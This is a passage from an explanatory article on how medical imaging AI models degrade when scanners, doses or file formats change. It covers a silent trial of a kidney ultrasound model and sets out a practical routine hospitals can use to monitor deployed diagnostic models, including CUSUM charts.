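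With this much variety, no developer is likely to have tested every combination of machine, dose and image processing. Siemens machines in the audit used from 80 to 150 percent of the standard dose, and one screening unit had image processing that no other Siemens site used. The model of machine can also make a large difference. In Kelly and colleagues' study of stored images, the AI recalled 6.3 percent of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9 percent of those imaged on a newer one.

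Suppose ten hospitals with the older machine each screen 10,000 women, which gives 6,300 recalls in total. Ten more hospitals then join, all with the newer machine, and screen 10,000 women each, which adds 10,900 recalls. Twice as many women are screened, but there are 2.7 times as many recalls. This assumes the machine explains the whole difference in recall rates, which is uncertain because the rates come from two different groups of women.

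Running several models in sequence adds errors too. A hospital might use one network to reconstruct an MRI scan, a second to turn it upright and a third to diagnose it. If an acquisition shift leaves 98 percent of results unchanged at each stage, and the stages are independent, the share that comes through all three unchanged is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.94

About 6 percent of results therefore change, three times as many as at one stage. If the stages tend to go wrong on the same images, the figure is lower. The errors grow no faster than the number of stages, but a hospital that tested only the last stage would expect only a third of the changes it gets.

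How often doctors catch the model's errors has a stronger effect. If a model makes 1,000 errors a year and doctors catch 80 percent of them, 200 reach patients. If doctors come to trust the model and catch only 60 percent, 400 reach patients, even though the model is no worse. If the number of scans also doubles, 800 errors reach patients, four times the original number.

It is harder to show whether doctors relax in this way. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked four readers at each of two British hospital groups to accept or reject AI findings on chest radiographs in ten sessions over three months. Agreement didn't change at one site, but at the other the fitted agreement rate rose from about 71 percent in the first session to 83 percent in the last.

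The study didn't record which findings were correct, so the readers may have learned when the AI was right. No individual reader crossed the limit the researchers had set for a real change in behaviour. Doctors can also drift towards accepting less from the AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that they accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, so a shift that produces false alarms can also lead them to ignore true ones.

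### The silent trial of a kidney ultrasound model

A hospital can find many of these problems before they affect anyone by running a silent trial, in which the model processes new patients' images as they arrive but the treating doctors don't see its answers. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that examines ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney. Most of these swellings resolve by themselves, and the model was meant to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage.

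On images held back from the original collection, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, it had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. It reported a blockage in all 523 kidney examinations, including the 387 of kidneys without one. The examinations came from 150 children. In real use, the model's results could have led to tests involving needles, catheters and radiation for the 105 children who had no blockage.

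The new patients were younger than those in the original collection, and the proportion of left and right kidneys had changed. Kwong and colleagues first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression discards some fine detail that PNG keeps. They saved the new images as JPEGs, ran the model again without retraining it, and got an AUROC of 0.84.

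That figure comes from the same patients they used to find the fault, so they retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidney examinations. The AUROC was 0.92. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the file format from that of retraining, but the first trial had already shown that the format caused most of the failure.

The model's performance at its decision threshold took longer to recover than its AUROC did. The researchers had chosen the threshold to detect 90 percent of blocked kidneys. After the format was fixed, the model detected 99 percent but correctly cleared only 26 percent of unblocked kidneys, compared with 69 percent on the original test images. In the second trial it cleared 52 percent. A team that monitored only the AUROC would have missed that the model was still giving many more false alarms than planned.

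Correcting the scores could not have fixed the model while its AUROC was 0.50, because such corrections preserve the model's ranking, which was no better than chance. A test of scanners would also have missed the fault, which was in another part of the process. A silent trial tests everything between the patient and the model's answer, including the file format, and requires little beyond computer time and a few months' wait. It can't show how doctors would react to the answers, since they never see them.

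### A monitoring routine

Equipment keeps changing after a silent trial ends. Only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA come with a plan for surveillance after release, according to a study cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that community hospitals in particular lack practical tools for checking a model on their own scanners. Most of the routine below needs only a spreadsheet and someone with time to look at it. The limits are examples, and each hospital should set its own.

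| Check | How often | What triggers action | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sent and answers returned, for each scanner | Daily | A scanner with no answers, or a rise in failures | Hospital IT |
| 200 stored images run through the model again | Weekly, and after any change to the model or server | Any score that differs from last time | Hospital IT, then the vendor |
| A phantom scanned on each machine | Monthly, and after every service or update | Noise, sharpness or brightness outside the usual range | Medical physicist |
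| Scores and share of positives, for each scanner | Weekly | Warning: running total above its limit. Stop: positives at twice the usual rate for two weeks | Lead radiologist |
| Equipment log | At every change | New scanner, software version, processing setting, dose level or file format | The person who made the change |
| Sample of images re-read by doctors who can't see the AI's answer | Monthly | More missed cases than in the original test | Lead radiologist |

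Running the model on the stored images again shows whether it has changed. A conventional network gives the same file the same score, so a different score means the vendor or the hospital has altered something. This check would have helped the hospitals in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers couldn't confirm that they were using the version FDA had cleared. The stored set should include many images that score close to the threshold.

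Stored images can't reveal a change in the scanner, so the routine also needs new scans of a phantom. If the phantom contains imitation disease, the hospital can also run the model on those scans. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* tested a commercial product on a phantom of a patient with three brain aneurysms and found that the product's results became inconsistent at low doses.

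The model's scores on real patients are the most direct sign of an acquisition shift. They need to be recorded separately for each scanner, because averaging over ten scanners can hide a change in one. Suppose a scanner images 250 women a week and the model normally calls ten of them (4 percent) positive. Chance would rarely raise that number to 20, so a fourfold rise like the one Mackenzie and colleagues describe would stand out in the first week. A rise to 15, however, could easily be due to chance.

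Luis and colleagues detect smaller shifts with a running total, known as a CUSUM chart. If p is the expected probability of a positive answer and the aim is to detect a doubling of the odds, the total changes after each patient by

- ln[2 / (1 + p)] if the answer is positive
- −ln(1 + p) if it is negative

In the usual version, the total never falls below zero. With p = 0.04, a positive adds 0.65 and a negative subtracts 0.04, so the total stays low as long as 4 percent are positive. If the odds of a positive double, the total climbs by about 3.5 a week. To set the alarm limit, Luis and colleagues simulated a stable model 5,000 times and chose a level that only 5 percent of the runs reached. They adjusted p for each patient's age and sex, so that an influx of older patients wouldn't look like a fault.

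Each chart still has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the period, so a hospital that runs 20 charts for different findings and scanners should expect one false alarm on average. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a shift has occurred.

The researchers also compared the images themselves and flagged 78 of 898 radiographs as unusual, most of them for real problems such as poor positioning. But they had calculated the limit for "unusual" from the same radiographs, using a method that flags a little under a tenth of any collection. To detect a change, the limit has to be calculated from images taken in an earlier period. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, likewise suggests recording, when the hospital accepts the model, what normal images look like.

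The equipment log helps staff trace alarms to their causes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from outside imaging. Clalit, an Israeli health service, used a model to predict which patients were likely to need hospital care. In March 2023 a laboratory switched to a new kit for one of the model's blood tests, but the monitoring system didn't detect the shifted values until mid-2023. The model gave that test little weight, so the effect was probably small, but a log entry would have alerted the team on the day of the switch.

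In radiology, part of the log can come from the image files. The Mayo Clinic's system sends an alert when a file lists a scanner model it hasn't seen before. Settings are harder to track. Mackenzie and colleagues found that each manufacturer stores them in a different place, and that some Hologic files hold up to 145 processing values with no explanation of what they mean. Staff should therefore write down every update themselves. They should also record name changes, because one AI model at Mayo stopped receiving images after someone renamed a type of scan.

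When an alarm sounds, the hospital can use the log and the patient records to narrow down the cause. If a machine was updated that week and the patient mix is the same as before, the update is probably the cause, and the hospital can reprocess raw data or compare a few hundred patients from before and after. If the log shows no update but the patient mix has changed, adjusting the threshold to restore the old share of positives would be a mistake, for the reason given above. If neither has changed, the hospital can use the stored images to check whether the model has changed.

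Scores can't show whether the answers are right, so doctors still need to re-read some images. Many hospitals could compare the model's answers with the radiologist's final report, as the joint statement suggests, but that comparison is no longer useful if radiologists have begun to copy the model. When the model is used to read images without a doctor, there is no report to compare. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images the AI has classified as normal.

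Re-reading images is a slow way to detect a fault. Suppose 0.5 percent of the images called normal contain missed disease, and a fault doubles this to 1 percent. Radiologists who re-read 200 of these images a month would find, on average, two missed cases instead of one. They would need to re-read about 1,600 images, which would take eight months, to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Faster checks therefore have to catch most faults, with re-reading as a backup.

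Hospitals need to keep monitoring records for as long as an investigation might need them. Luis and colleagues lost the score and image data from one of their two sites because the system deleted them after 30 days. In British breast screening, women return every three years, so some missed cancers are found only at the next visit. A service that has deleted its scores by then can't check how the model scored those women's earlier mammograms.

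Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop limits, a named person who approves each update, and a plan for going back to the previous version. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that hospitals can't always reverse a scanner update. If a scanner update causes a problem and can't be reversed, the lead radiologist has to switch the model off for that machine until the model passes a new test, and the hospital needs enough doctors to read the images in the meantime.
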